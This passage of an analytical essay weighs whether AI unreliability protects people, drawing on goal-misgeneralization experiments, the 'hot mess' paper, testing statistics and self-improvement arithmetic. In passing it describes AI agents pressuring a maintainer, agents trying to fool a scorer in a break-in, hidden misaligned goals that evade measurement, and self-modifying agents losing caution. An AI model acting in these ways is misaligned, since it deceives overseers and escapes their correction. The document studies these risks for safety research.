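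This case gives the sceptic more support than the break-in at Hugging Face does. The agent had to persuade a maintainer who could examine the code and take time to decide, and its attempts to pressure the maintainer drew attention to it. However, one careful maintainer's response is weak evidence of how thousands of others would respond.

### Laboratory work

Attempts take much more effort when somebody has to carry them out by hand. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with biological laboratory work. Among novices who had help from models available in mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without that help. The trial therefore found no evidence that the models made novices more likely to complete the whole sequence.

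A model can explain a laboratory procedure, but a person still has to carry it out. An experiment may take days to fail, and the failure often doesn't reveal which step went wrong. If the model's advice is subtly wrong, a novice may blame their own technique and repeat the experiment with the same mistake. These are plausible reasons for the result, but the trial can't confirm them because it compares novices with and without help and doesn't measure how many failures the models' errors caused.

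A low success rate alone offers little protection. If 13 novices each had a 5.2% chance of completing the sequence, there would be an even chance that at least one did. The protection comes from what each attempt requires, including a person, a laboratory, materials and a lot of time.

The trial tested novices and older models. More skilled people might benefit more, and newer models might help more. But completing a set of laboratory tasks is far from making a biological weapon.

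### Which tasks make unreliability protective

Unreliability protects people most when each attempt takes a lot of time or scarce resources. An attacker who needs 300 attempts can make them if each takes a few minutes of computer time, but not if each uses up a rare material or a month of a skilled person's work. Slow feedback also protects people, because it leaves time for fewer attempts and makes it harder to learn from each failure. Physical steps usually present an attacker with both obstacles. Nobody can set up 1,000 laboratories in the minutes it takes a developer to start 1,000 copies of an agent.

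If defenders are alert, an attacker's unreliability can protect its targets even when attempts are easy to repeat. The defenders have to notice failures, respond before the attacker can make many more attempts, and fix the weakness instead of only blocking one account. It also helps if they warn other possible targets.

A task can be slow or expensive to attempt without alerting anyone. A failed experiment in a private laboratory may take months and leave no sign that an outsider could see, so making materials harder to obtain would do more against it than better monitoring. Monitoring would do more against a network attack, because a failed one takes very little time or money but usually leaves a record that a defender could find.

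The protection also weakens as the system improves, even if it still fails often. If defenders notice 10% of failures, raising the chance of success on each attempt from 1% to 10% raises the chance of eventual success from 9% to 53%.

### Whether a global catastrophe has these features

Most ways of causing mass deaths or the lasting breakdown of institutions have some of these protective features, but not at every stage. In the imagined attack on a power grid, software can easily try again and again to break into one company's computers. Keeping the power off for months is much harder, because engineers would repair the damage and companies that had detected the attack would warn the others.

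The early stages of developing a biological weapon are slow, physical and expensive, so errors there make success much less likely. But if someone released a disease that spread easily from person to person, one success could be enough, because the disease would keep spreading without further help from the attacker or the AI system.

Unreliability would be a serious obstacle for a misaligned agent that had to stay hidden while it gained lasting control, but only if people correctly identified a failure and stopped the system. At OpenAI, people restarted their tests after an outage, and agents were soon communicating again.

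The system's odds of success also depend on the society around it. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* points out that a hostile AI with no exotic technology or unusual power to manipulate people could do little in seventeenth-century London. It would have far more opportunities in a connected society, where it could rent computing power almost anonymously and impersonate people online. The essay argues for making society more resilient, which it suggests might be easier than making AI pursue the right goals.

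The risk to the world depends on how many attempts everyone makes in total. If each serious attempt at a catastrophe had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and there were 1,000 independent attempts a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be almost 10%. Nobody knows either number, and the attempts would not be equally dangerous. But a long run of failures would not prove that the risk was negligible, because at those odds 1,000 attempts in a row would probably all fail.

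If people learn from failed attempts, later ones can also become less likely to succeed. One investigator of the Hugging Face break-in, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. If AI systems become more likely to succeed on each attempt, defenders will have to notice a larger share of failures, or make each attempt require more resources, just to keep the risk from rising.

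## Failures that leave competence intact or do harm themselves

An unreliable AI system can keep its skill and apply it to the wrong goal, and a malfunction can cause a disaster as well as prevent one. The argument that unreliable AI is harmless depends on the assumption that every failure is a loss of competence that does no serious harm itself. The same assumption underlies calculations about repeated attacks, in which a failed attempt is simply wasted.

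### Wrong facts and wrong values

Steinhardt's *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015) makes much the same point about values that Yudkowsky had made to him in 2013. An AI regularly gets evidence that corrects its factual errors, but it might never get evidence that it has learned the wrong values. Steinhardt considers this difference fundamental, not just a weakness of the methods of the time.

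Suppose an AI system schedules operations for a hospital. If it estimates that a hip replacement takes one hour when it takes two, the first day's schedule overruns and the mistake is obvious. Now suppose the system has learned to shorten the waiting list, but the hospital wants it to get patients treated. It might remove everyone who misses a phone call. The list gets shorter, just as the system predicted, and nothing in its records shows that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

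People can correct an AI system's values where the world doesn't. Steinhardt doubted that this would be easy, because people are often wrong about their own values and often act against them, so examples of good behaviour would contain systematic errors. When he wrote in 2015, programmers specified the goals of almost all AI systems by hand. Developers now train language models on people's ratings of their outputs, so values are corrected more than they were then. But raters can correct only behaviour that they see and recognise as wrong.

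Steinhardt considered it unlikely but not implausible that a highly capable AI would gain power and harm people by pursuing too narrow a goal. He rejected the strongest form of Bostrom's claim that an agent's beliefs and values are independent.

### Agents that ran past the coin

Early demonstrations of a skilled agent with the wrong goal came from simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the enemies but ran past the coin to the end of the level.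 In another game, an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the researchers put the cheese elsewhere.

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in unfamiliar conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Earlier research had mostly studied agents that stopped doing anything sensible in such conditions, which is the kind of failure the sceptic has in mind.

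An agent with the wrong goal can still get a respectable score. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59% of levels when it was moved, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small advantage might come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent heading for the end of a level will often bump into the coin on the way. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues did find some sign of attraction to the coin in the original experiments, where their agents missed it less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have.

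More varied training largely solved the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed the coin at random within the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then learned to collect coins anywhere. The fix was easy because the researchers already knew that the original training levels hadn't separated the coin from the end of the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a way to find such cases automatically. The training procedure selects situations with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that always runs to the end of the level has high regret on levels where the coin is elsewhere, so training concentrates on those levels. The paper reports that this reduces goal misgeneralization. Choosing levels where the agent's reward is low can work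 less well, because some levels offer little reward to any agent. Neither approach helps if the reward is wrong.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals agents carry into unfamiliar conditions. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Most then learned to find a second kind of object. Brown and Young put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. The 276 pairs of objects included colours and shapes that no agent had met in training.

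Training had rewarded the agents only for reaching one particular object, but when they had to choose between two others, their choices mostly fitted a consistent ranking. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents still favoured features of their first goal after learning a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second goal's new feature much less, so the order of training could change what they ended up pursuing.

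These mazes are deliberately simple and the agents are tiny compared with a language model, so the results can't show what goals a leading model has. But leading models are also trained in several stages, and the experiment gives a reason not to assume that the last stage erases the effects of earlier ones. It is also evidence against the idea that an agent in unfamiliar conditions will fail in a harmlessly random way.

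### What a clean test record can rule out

A tester who tried the CoinRun agent only on ordinary levels would have no reason to suspect that it had the wrong goal. Tests can also miss a failure because it is rare.

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the chance of failure on each trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

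(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A higher failure rate would probably have produced at least one failure, so testers can rule it out with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out a lower one.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
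| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the testers need about 474,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to rule out the same rate. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a standard of one failure in a billion uses for safety-critical systems, which would take three billion trials without a failure.

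If each trial takes an hour, 1,000 copies of an agent running at once can finish 300,000 trials in less than two weeks. Judging the results may take far longer. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need 50,000 hours, or more than 25 working years. An automatic verifier is faster, but it counts some subtle failures as successes. If it catches only one failure in ten, the testers need three million clean trials instead of 300,000.

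The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. The limit it gives is not guaranteed to hold after a context change, which is a move to conditions unlike those in which a component was trained and tested. If a CoinRun agent completes 300,000 ordinary levels without a failure, its failure rate on such levels is very probably below 1 in 100,000. But if it behaves like the agent in *CoinRun*, it will miss the coin 41% of the time when the coin is not in its usual place. Even if only one level in 100 is of this kind, the overall failure rate will be about 0.41%, more than 400 times that limit. Taking a vote among several copies of the agent wouldn't help, because their errors would be correlated.

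Conditions can change without anyone noticing. Steinhardt cites a program for identifying names in text whose accuracy fell from 92% on one dataset to 58% on another that looked similar. He observes that researchers know a model will work on data like its training data but have few practical ways to predict where else it will work. He distinguishes this problem from opacity, which concerns how a model works now. The two are connected, because if developers could read "go to the end of the level" inside the CoinRun agent, they would know what it would do if the coin were moved, without testing it.

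### When the malfunction is the harm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer over the early internet. He meant it to spread widely without drawing attention. According to the American appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that people would block it by making their computers falsely report that they did, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the copies would make this check. Copies piled up, and many computers slowed to a halt or crashed. The usual estimate, which is little more than a guess, is that the worm reached about 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet.

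The mistake ruined Morris's plan for the worm to spread quietly, because people notice when their computers stop working. To that extent it made the worm less competent, as the sceptic would expect, but it also caused most of the damage.

Several things limited the damage. The worm could run on only two types of computer, and it didn't delete or alter files. Programmers at several universities took it apart and circulated fixes within a day or so, although the congestion slowed them down. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the message got through too late to help.

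In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, programs caused harm while doing largely what their owners had designed them to do. The American regulators' joint report describes a program that a fund company used to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. It relied on volume as a sign of demand, much as the CoinRun agent relied on the end of the level as a sign of the coin. High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-speed trading programs were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding much real demand. The selling program therefore sold faster as the price fell.

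People still dispute how much this one program contributed. American prosecutors later charged a London trader with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. Steinhardt briefly cites the crash as a result of opaque systems. The owners of the trading programs could read their own code, but none could foresee how the programs would behave together.

An automatic rule at the futures exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Stock exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

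Neither malfunction came close to causing mass deaths or the lasting breakdown of institutions. In both cases, people or rules outside the faulty software could stop it, and much of the damage was reversible. A malfunction would be more dangerous if it spread faster than people could respond or destroyed something they couldn't restore. Making the software less reliable would not reduce either danger.

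### Consistent and inconsistent errors

In January 2026, researchers tried to measure whether AI systems fail more by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same questions and divided their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if all the errors are consistent and 1 if they are all inconsistent.

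For a single coding test that a model passes with probability q, the error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). The error-incoherence is therefore q. The steady system solves the same six tasks out of ten every time, while the erratic system has a 60% chance of solving each one. If each task has a single test, both have an average error of 0.4. The steady system's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The erratic system's error is 0.16 squared bias and 0.24 variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.6.

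Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

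Their most robust finding was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to a question about being disconnected.

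Larger models were not reliably more or less consistent. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, size made little difference or made errors slightly less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

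The paper also reports a survey in which separate groups of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence and by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey can't show how an AI system will behave, but the theory that the paper tests came from it.

Averaging several answers divided the variance by the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Averaging ten independent answers from the erratic system would reduce its variance from 0.24 to 0.024. Like voting, averaging can't remove errors that the answers share. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent often can't average its actions in the real world, because it can't undo them and start again.

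Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained the system to have. Their online summary gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They don't claim that such an AI would be safe. They also accept that an AI might skillfully pursue a goal that developers trained into it by mistake. Their tasks had clear targets, and if a training target is itself wrong, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve.

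### Whether inconsistent answers say anything about goals

RobertM, a LessWrong contributor, soon objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence describes the make-up of a model's errors but not how many there are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would have almost the highest possible error-incoherence, although it would hardly ever be wrong. A broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would score as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that the paper's abstract gives too much weight to the cases where larger models were less consistent.

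One of the researchers replied in the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He accepted that parts of the online summary were sloppy, and the team revised it to make clear that the measure covers only the make-up of errors, but he defended the paper's main conclusions. He argued that if a very capable model's few remaining errors were inconsistent, separate copies would be less likely to pursue the same wrong goal, and any one copy would be less likely to pursue it for long. This is a reasonable point about a misaligned agent with a long plan, but it doesn't reduce the concern about accidents, where a single error may be enough to cause harm.

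A less coherent system can also be more dangerous because it is more capable. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the theory in 2023 and co-wrote the paper, suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently, according to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. If total capability doubles while that fraction falls from 80% to 60%, effective capability still rises by half.

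*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about longer reasoning, arguing that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers seem plausible than a short one can. If so, longer attempts would produce more varied errors because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The hot mess paper's comparison of short and long attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. The objection seems weaker for the coding tasks, where a model has to write a working program rather than argue for one of four options.

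More mistakes don't necessarily mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. If a harder task lowered the chance of passing every coding test from 60% to 30%, error-incoherence would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. One commenter called the finding trivial because models make more mistakes on complex tasks, but that alone doesn't explain the rise in error-incoherence that the researchers measured.

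Another commenter pointed out that acting unpredictably can be the best strategy. A good player of rock, paper, scissors chooses at random, and would look highly inconsistent if someone scored every move against one correct answer. An attacker might likewise vary its methods to avoid detection. Consistent errors, meanwhile, don't always come from a goal. GPT-5's repeated wrong fixes in Mehta's test most likely came from misreading the bug report. RobertM similarly argues that a lack of ability caused the bias in the small models that imitated a mathematical procedure.

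The strongest defence of the paper in the discussion is based on goal misgeneralization. A capable agent with the wrong goal should fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did when it kept running to the end of the level. Inconsistent failures in very capable models would therefore be some evidence that they didn't have such a goal. The commenter who argued this considered it extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. RobertM replied that a model hiding its goals would look friendly while people measured it, so its visible errors would be ordinary mistakes.

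The CoinRun agent illustrates the difficulty without any deception. On ordinary levels the coin is at the end, so the agent's only errors are slips such as running into an enemy, which might well be inconsistent. If someone moves the coin, most of its errors become consistent. The agent has the same goal in both cases, but that goal can cause errors only when the coin has moved. Test questions with known answers mostly resemble the ordinary levels, because a model with a bad goal may have no reason to answer them wrongly. The questions about accepting changes are closer to the moved-coin test, but they record what a model writes about itself, which may differ from what it would do.

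An agent can also keep pursuing the same aim even when its methods are inconsistent. Most of the actions in the break-in at Hugging Face led nowhere, but hundreds of agents kept looking for a way to fool the scorer. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't easily measure open-ended goals, because it needs a definite target. Their results provide useful evidence about how models make mistakes on long tasks, but little about what a model would try to achieve given the chance.

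### Which failures protect people

A failure protects people if it stops a dangerous plan before the plan does any harm. An agent that loses track of its instructions halfway through an attack on a power grid will probably fail. If the same agent were running the grid, losing track could cause a blackout. Whether the same fault protects people therefore depends on the agent's job.

A wrong goal gives no such protection. If the CoinRun agent stopped running into enemies, it would only get better at reaching the wrong place.

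Developers therefore need to know what kind of failure they are repairing. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes tests to tell them apart. An agent might do something harmful because it lost track of a warning it read earlier, never looked for the relevant information, or has the wrong values. To test for a lost warning, a developer can repeat the warning just before the decision and see whether the agent behaves differently. To test for missing information, the developer can prompt the agent to ask for more before it acts. Failures that persist after both changes probably come from the agent's values. The post predicts that most failures will be lost warnings, but it reports no results.

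In these experiments, researchers treat the agent as opaque and study it by changing its situation. This can work only on failures that someone has noticed, and a wrong goal may cause no failures until conditions change. To look for a wrong goal in advance, researchers have to separate things that always occurred together in training. Brown and Young could do this because they had only 24 kinds of object to compare, and they still needed 27,600 runs for each agent, 100 for every pair. With 1,000 kinds, the same method would take about 50 million runs. A developer of a general-purpose agent doesn't even have a complete list of things to compare. Reliable methods for reading a model's goals from its internals would avoid much of this work. Without them, a long record of good behaviour can't show whether an agent has the right goal or just hasn't met the conditions that would reveal a wrong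 one.

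## What a system needs in order to improve its own components

The argument that unreliable AI is harmless also assumes that the components do not get better. People improve them all the time, and an AI system can help by changing its own components or building those of its successor, both of which are self-improvement. An unreliable system will make mistakes in this work too, so whether it makes more improvements than harmful changes depends mostly on how well the changes are checked.

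### Proposing changes and checking them

Suppose a coding agent tries to improve its own harness. It proposes changes, such as a new instruction or a faster way to search files, and a verifier decides which to keep. A share q of the proposals would help, each by an amount g, and the rest would do harm, each by an amount h. The verifier accepts helpful changes with probability a and harmful ones with probability b. The agent improves on average if

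q·a·g > (1 − q)·b·h

If one proposed change in five helps, helpful and harmful changes are equally large, and the verifier accepts 90% of the helpful ones, then whether the agent improves depends on the share of harmful ones the verifier accepts. If it accepts 10% of them, 1,000 proposals lead to 180 helpful changes and 80 harmful ones, so the agent improves. If it accepts 30%, the number of harmful changes rises to 240, and the agent gets worse. The agent breaks even at 22.5%.

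An agent whose ideas are bad four times out of five can therefore still improve itself if its verifier is good enough, even if it isn't perfect. When b is 10%, the agent can improve even though nearly a third of the changes it keeps are harmful.

The next table shows the largest share of harmful changes that a verifier can accept before the agent stops improving, for a verifier that accepts 90% of helpful changes.

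| Share of proposals that help | Limit if harm and help are equally large | Limit if harm is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 9% |
| 20% | 22.5% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

A strict verifier can make up for a poor proposer. When one proposal in 20 helps, a verifier that accepts 90% of helpful changes and 10% of harmful ones makes the agent worse. A stricter verifier that accepts only 45% of helpful changes but 1% of harmful ones makes it better. Rejecting more than half of the helpful changes matters little if the agent can produce more in minutes, but it matters a lot if testing each one takes an expensive training run.

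Two mediocre verifiers can also be as useful as one good one. Suppose each accepts 90% of helpful changes and 30% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent. If the agent keeps only the changes that both accept, it keeps 81% of the helpful changes and 9% of the harmful ones, which is enough for improvement when one in five proposed changes is helpful. The second verifier doesn't help if it accepts the same harmful changes as the first.

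The model is simple, and its numbers would change in practice. A badly designed harness can be improved in many ways, while most changes to a well-tuned one make it worse. As the agent improves, q probably falls, and the verifier has to become stricter for the improvement to continue.

### Training on answers that a verifier accepts

Developers often improve a model by having it answer the same question many times, scoring the answers automatically, and training it to give more answers like those that scored well. This needs much less from the verifier. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a common version of this training in which the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. In their simplest case, the share p of wrong answers to a question changes at the rate

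dp/dt = −η · (a − b)/σ · p²(1 − p)²

Here a and b are the probabilities that the verifier accepts a right answer and a wrong one, η sets the speed of training, and σ is the spread of the scores. Only a − b can change the direction of training. If a is larger than b, wrong answers eventually disappear, and a poor verifier only slows this down. If b is larger, wrong answers replace the right ones.

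A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would therefore be good enough for training, although it makes the self-editing agent worse. If a model is right 20% of the time, 43% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, so the model improves by learning to imitate them even though most are wrong. But an agent that edits itself can always leave things as they are, and if 57% of a batch of changes are harmful, it would do better to make none of them.

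Experiments broadly support the theory. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting the verifier's decisions. Accuracy rose with training when a was larger than b and fell when a was smaller. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar experiment. The best score during training was 0.892 when the verifier made each kind of error 5% of the time, 0.869 when it made each 30% of the time, and 0.781 when it was no better than chance. Most of these figures come from a single run, so the smaller differences mean little.

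If a model never gets a question right, p is 1 and the formula gives a rate of change of zero, because there are no right answers to reinforce. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can make a model more reliable at what it can already sometimes do, but can't dependably take it beyond that.

Real verifiers also err systematically, unlike the corrupted ones, which erred at random. A verifier can therefore be good on average and still reward the same subtle failure every time it comes up. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that language models acting as judges tend to give credit for wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers reject right answers in an unexpected form. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on weak sets of software tests with naturally occurring gaps. As the theory predicts, wrong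 programs did not become more common overall. But close to half of the reward the tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated in certain tasks.

### When a model can judge its own work

A compiler or a set of tests can verify software, but many tasks have no comparable check. The system might then have to judge its own proposals, which would seem to require the ability it lacks, unless judging an answer is easier than producing one.

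Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied when a model can use ratings of its own answers to improve. They had each model answer every question 128 times and then rate its answers. They calculated how much more accurate the highly rated answers were than the full set, and called this difference the generation-verification gap. If the gap is zero, the ratings contain no information that the model could use to improve.

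The gap varied widely with the task and the model. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly every method of rating, even though they got some problems right. Larger models did gain, and the gap, as a share of the room left for improvement, grew steadily with the computing power used to train them. On factual questions, there was almost no gap for models of any size. A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise the right answer either. The largest model from one family answered 41% of the factual questions correctly, and filtering its answers added less than one percentage point.

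In the most surprising result, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 2% of small Sudoku puzzles and gained nothing by checking its own answers, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. A model with 72 billion parameters solved 9%, and about 26% after filtering its answers this way. Even easy checking requires some ability, and a system below that level can't start to improve itself by this method.

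When Song and colleagues used one model to rate another's answers, the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger answerer. It shrank, they explain, because a better model's errors are harder to detect. A self-improving system therefore has to improve its verifier as well. Otherwise b rises as the system gets better, because a larger share of its remaining mistakes are subtle.

Repeating the process soon stopped helping. Song and colleagues trained models of four sizes on their own filtered answers to school mathematics problems, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models became more likely to be right on a single attempt, but they lost some capability, in that they were less likely to be right at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise right answers they rarely gave, and settled on wrong ones.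 Voting can't correct those errors, because the models now make them consistently.

These models are from 2023 and 2024, before most developers trained models to reason at length, and later ones may be much better at judging their own answers. Song and colleagues also found that different ways of rating answers often disagreed, and that keeping only the answers that passed all of them usually helped. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites later work that also tries to improve verification, by using more computing power for it. But the models in these experiments only rated their own answers, which gave them no new information about the world. The rapid halt is therefore weak evidence of how far a system could go if it could get such information by running programs, doing experiments or asking people.

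### Properties that the verifier can't see

A verifier that measures one thing gives no protection to anything else. Suppose the self-editing agent's verifier measures only how many programming tasks it completes, while its users also want it to respect limits on what it may access. If a change's effect on this caution has nothing to do with its effect on the score, the verifier accepts changes that make the agent more cautious exactly as often as those that make it less so. For caution, a = b, and the condition for improvement becomes

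q·g > (1 − q)·h

Here q, g and h describe the effects on caution. If the effects are equally large, caution declines whenever most changes reduce it.

In the earlier example, the agent kept 260 changes out of 1,000 and its score rose by 100 units. If 60% of all changes reduce caution by one unit and 40% increase it by one, the same 260 changes reduce caution by 52 units. Anyone who watched only the score would see steady progress. Even with a verifier that judged the score perfectly, the agent would keep 200 changes, gaining 200 units of score and losing 40 of caution.

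If developers worked hard to give an agent a property such as caution, the agent probably has much more of it than it would have had by chance. A change that ignores the property then has more ways to reduce it than to increase it, which is some reason to expect most changes to reduce it. An agent that was reckless to begin with might become more cautious by accident.

The effects may also be related. An agent that stops asking for permission probably finishes more tasks, so a verifier that measures finished tasks would accept that change more often than its opposite. Then b would be greater than a for caution, and the verifier would make caution decline faster.

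*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model it examined became less safe after training on data the model itself had generated. Measurements after every ten training steps showed that safety declined gradually. *SEABench* (2026) objects that earlier work on such declines compared agents before and after they changed themselves, but didn't show that the changes caused the failures. Chance or other factors might have contributed.

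Even a weak check can stop this kind of drift if people know what to look for. If 60% of changes reduce caution, the rest increase it, and the effects are equally large, the check only has to accept the changes that increase caution at more than 1.5 times the rate of those that reduce it. For example, it could accept 90% of the changes that increase caution and 55% of those that reduce it. If 90% of changes reduce caution, the first rate has to be more than nine times the second. But someone has to think of measuring the property and find a test that reveals it, which is especially hard for goals.

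Buck Shlegeris, speaking for himself while he worked at MIRI, expected that the goals of systems built with ordinary machine learning would shift by accident as the systems improved themselves. He compared this to trying to make a physicist by giving a ten-year-old mind-altering drugs and the means to do brain surgery on themselves. The child might become cleverer but would probably want different things. He doubted that tools for inspecting models, or training them on deliberately hard cases, would solve the problem, and thought researchers needed a much clearer understanding of what they were building. Someone replied that this was an argument against the usual approach but not evidence that another would work.

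The arithmetic supports Shlegeris's mechanism, since goals can drift without anyone intending it and without the system becoming less capable, but it doesn't support his pessimism about every remedy. A tool that revealed only some of the changes in a model's goals could still be enough if most changes to the model did little or no harm to its goals.

### Whether one bad change can ruin everything

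The condition for improvement describes an average, so a system can meet it and still be ruined by a single change. In 2013, Yudkowsky called each self-modification a potentially critical failure. If each accepted change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the system without anyone noticing, the system has a 77% chance of surviving 260 changes but only about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Its average performance could keep rising until the change that ruins it.

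This is the compounding formula again, with the same assumptions, but the risk from each change need not stay constant. If it starts at 1 in 1,000 and each change makes the next one 1% less risky, the system's chance of surviving stays above 90%, however many changes it makes. A system that got better at checking its work could plausibly reduce its risk this way, but one that put all of its effort into speed might not.

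People can also repair a bad change by restoring an earlier version. This works if somebody notices the fault while the old version still exists and people still control the system. It works less well if the fault is in the verifier, because a verifier that classifies harmful changes as helpful will approve more of them and reject the repair.

A long series of successful changes is some evidence that no such fault exists. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky said that after 1,000 successful draws from the same barrel, he would trust the next one. He didn't think self-improvement was like that, because a much more capable system would operate in conditions that nobody could test beforehand. Each improvement also slightly changes the context in which the system's own verifier works. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that a fixed judge becomes less useful as the model it judges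 gets better.

If an AI could understand and rebuild its own modules, as Amodei expected, it would know what a change would do before making it, so more of its proposed changes would help and fewer would be dangerous. This seems realistic for the harness, which is ordinary software that an agent can read, but less so for the trained model, whose insides are opaque to people and, as far as anyone knows, to the model itself. A system can still train a better model without understanding it, as people do, but it has to rely on testing the result.

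### Gaining capability without losing reliability

An improved system is not much use if it fails more often, and some ways of adding capability make failures more likely. Christiano's method of combining many weaker agents has this problem. He proposed a vote to reduce failures, but voting also lowers capability somewhat. He then asked when alternating between combining and voting would improve the agent overall.

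Say that a capability step adds an amount Δ′ of capability and multiplies the error rate by R′, while a reliability step costs an amount Δ of capability and divides the error rate by R. To keep the error rate where it was, each capability step needs log R′ / log R reliability steps. The agent gains overall if what they cost is less than what the capability step added, which gives Christiano's condition:

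Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

Each side is an exchange rate between capability and reliability. Suppose a capability step adds 4 units of capability and makes errors eight times as common, while a reliability step halves the error rate. Three reliability steps then return the error rate to its starting level. If each one uses up 1 unit of capability, the agent gains 1 unit per cycle without becoming less reliable. If each uses up 1.5 units, the agent loses half a unit per cycle. An agent with a net gain can use some of it for extra reliability steps and become both more capable and more reliable.

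The condition is easiest to meet when errors are already rare. At best, Christiano's vote reduces an error rate of ε to about 3ε², which makes errors about three times rarer if they start at 10%, but more than 300 times rarer if they start at 0.1%. Below some error rate, the vote more than offsets the capability step and the agent can go on improving, but a system that starts above that rate might never begin to improve.

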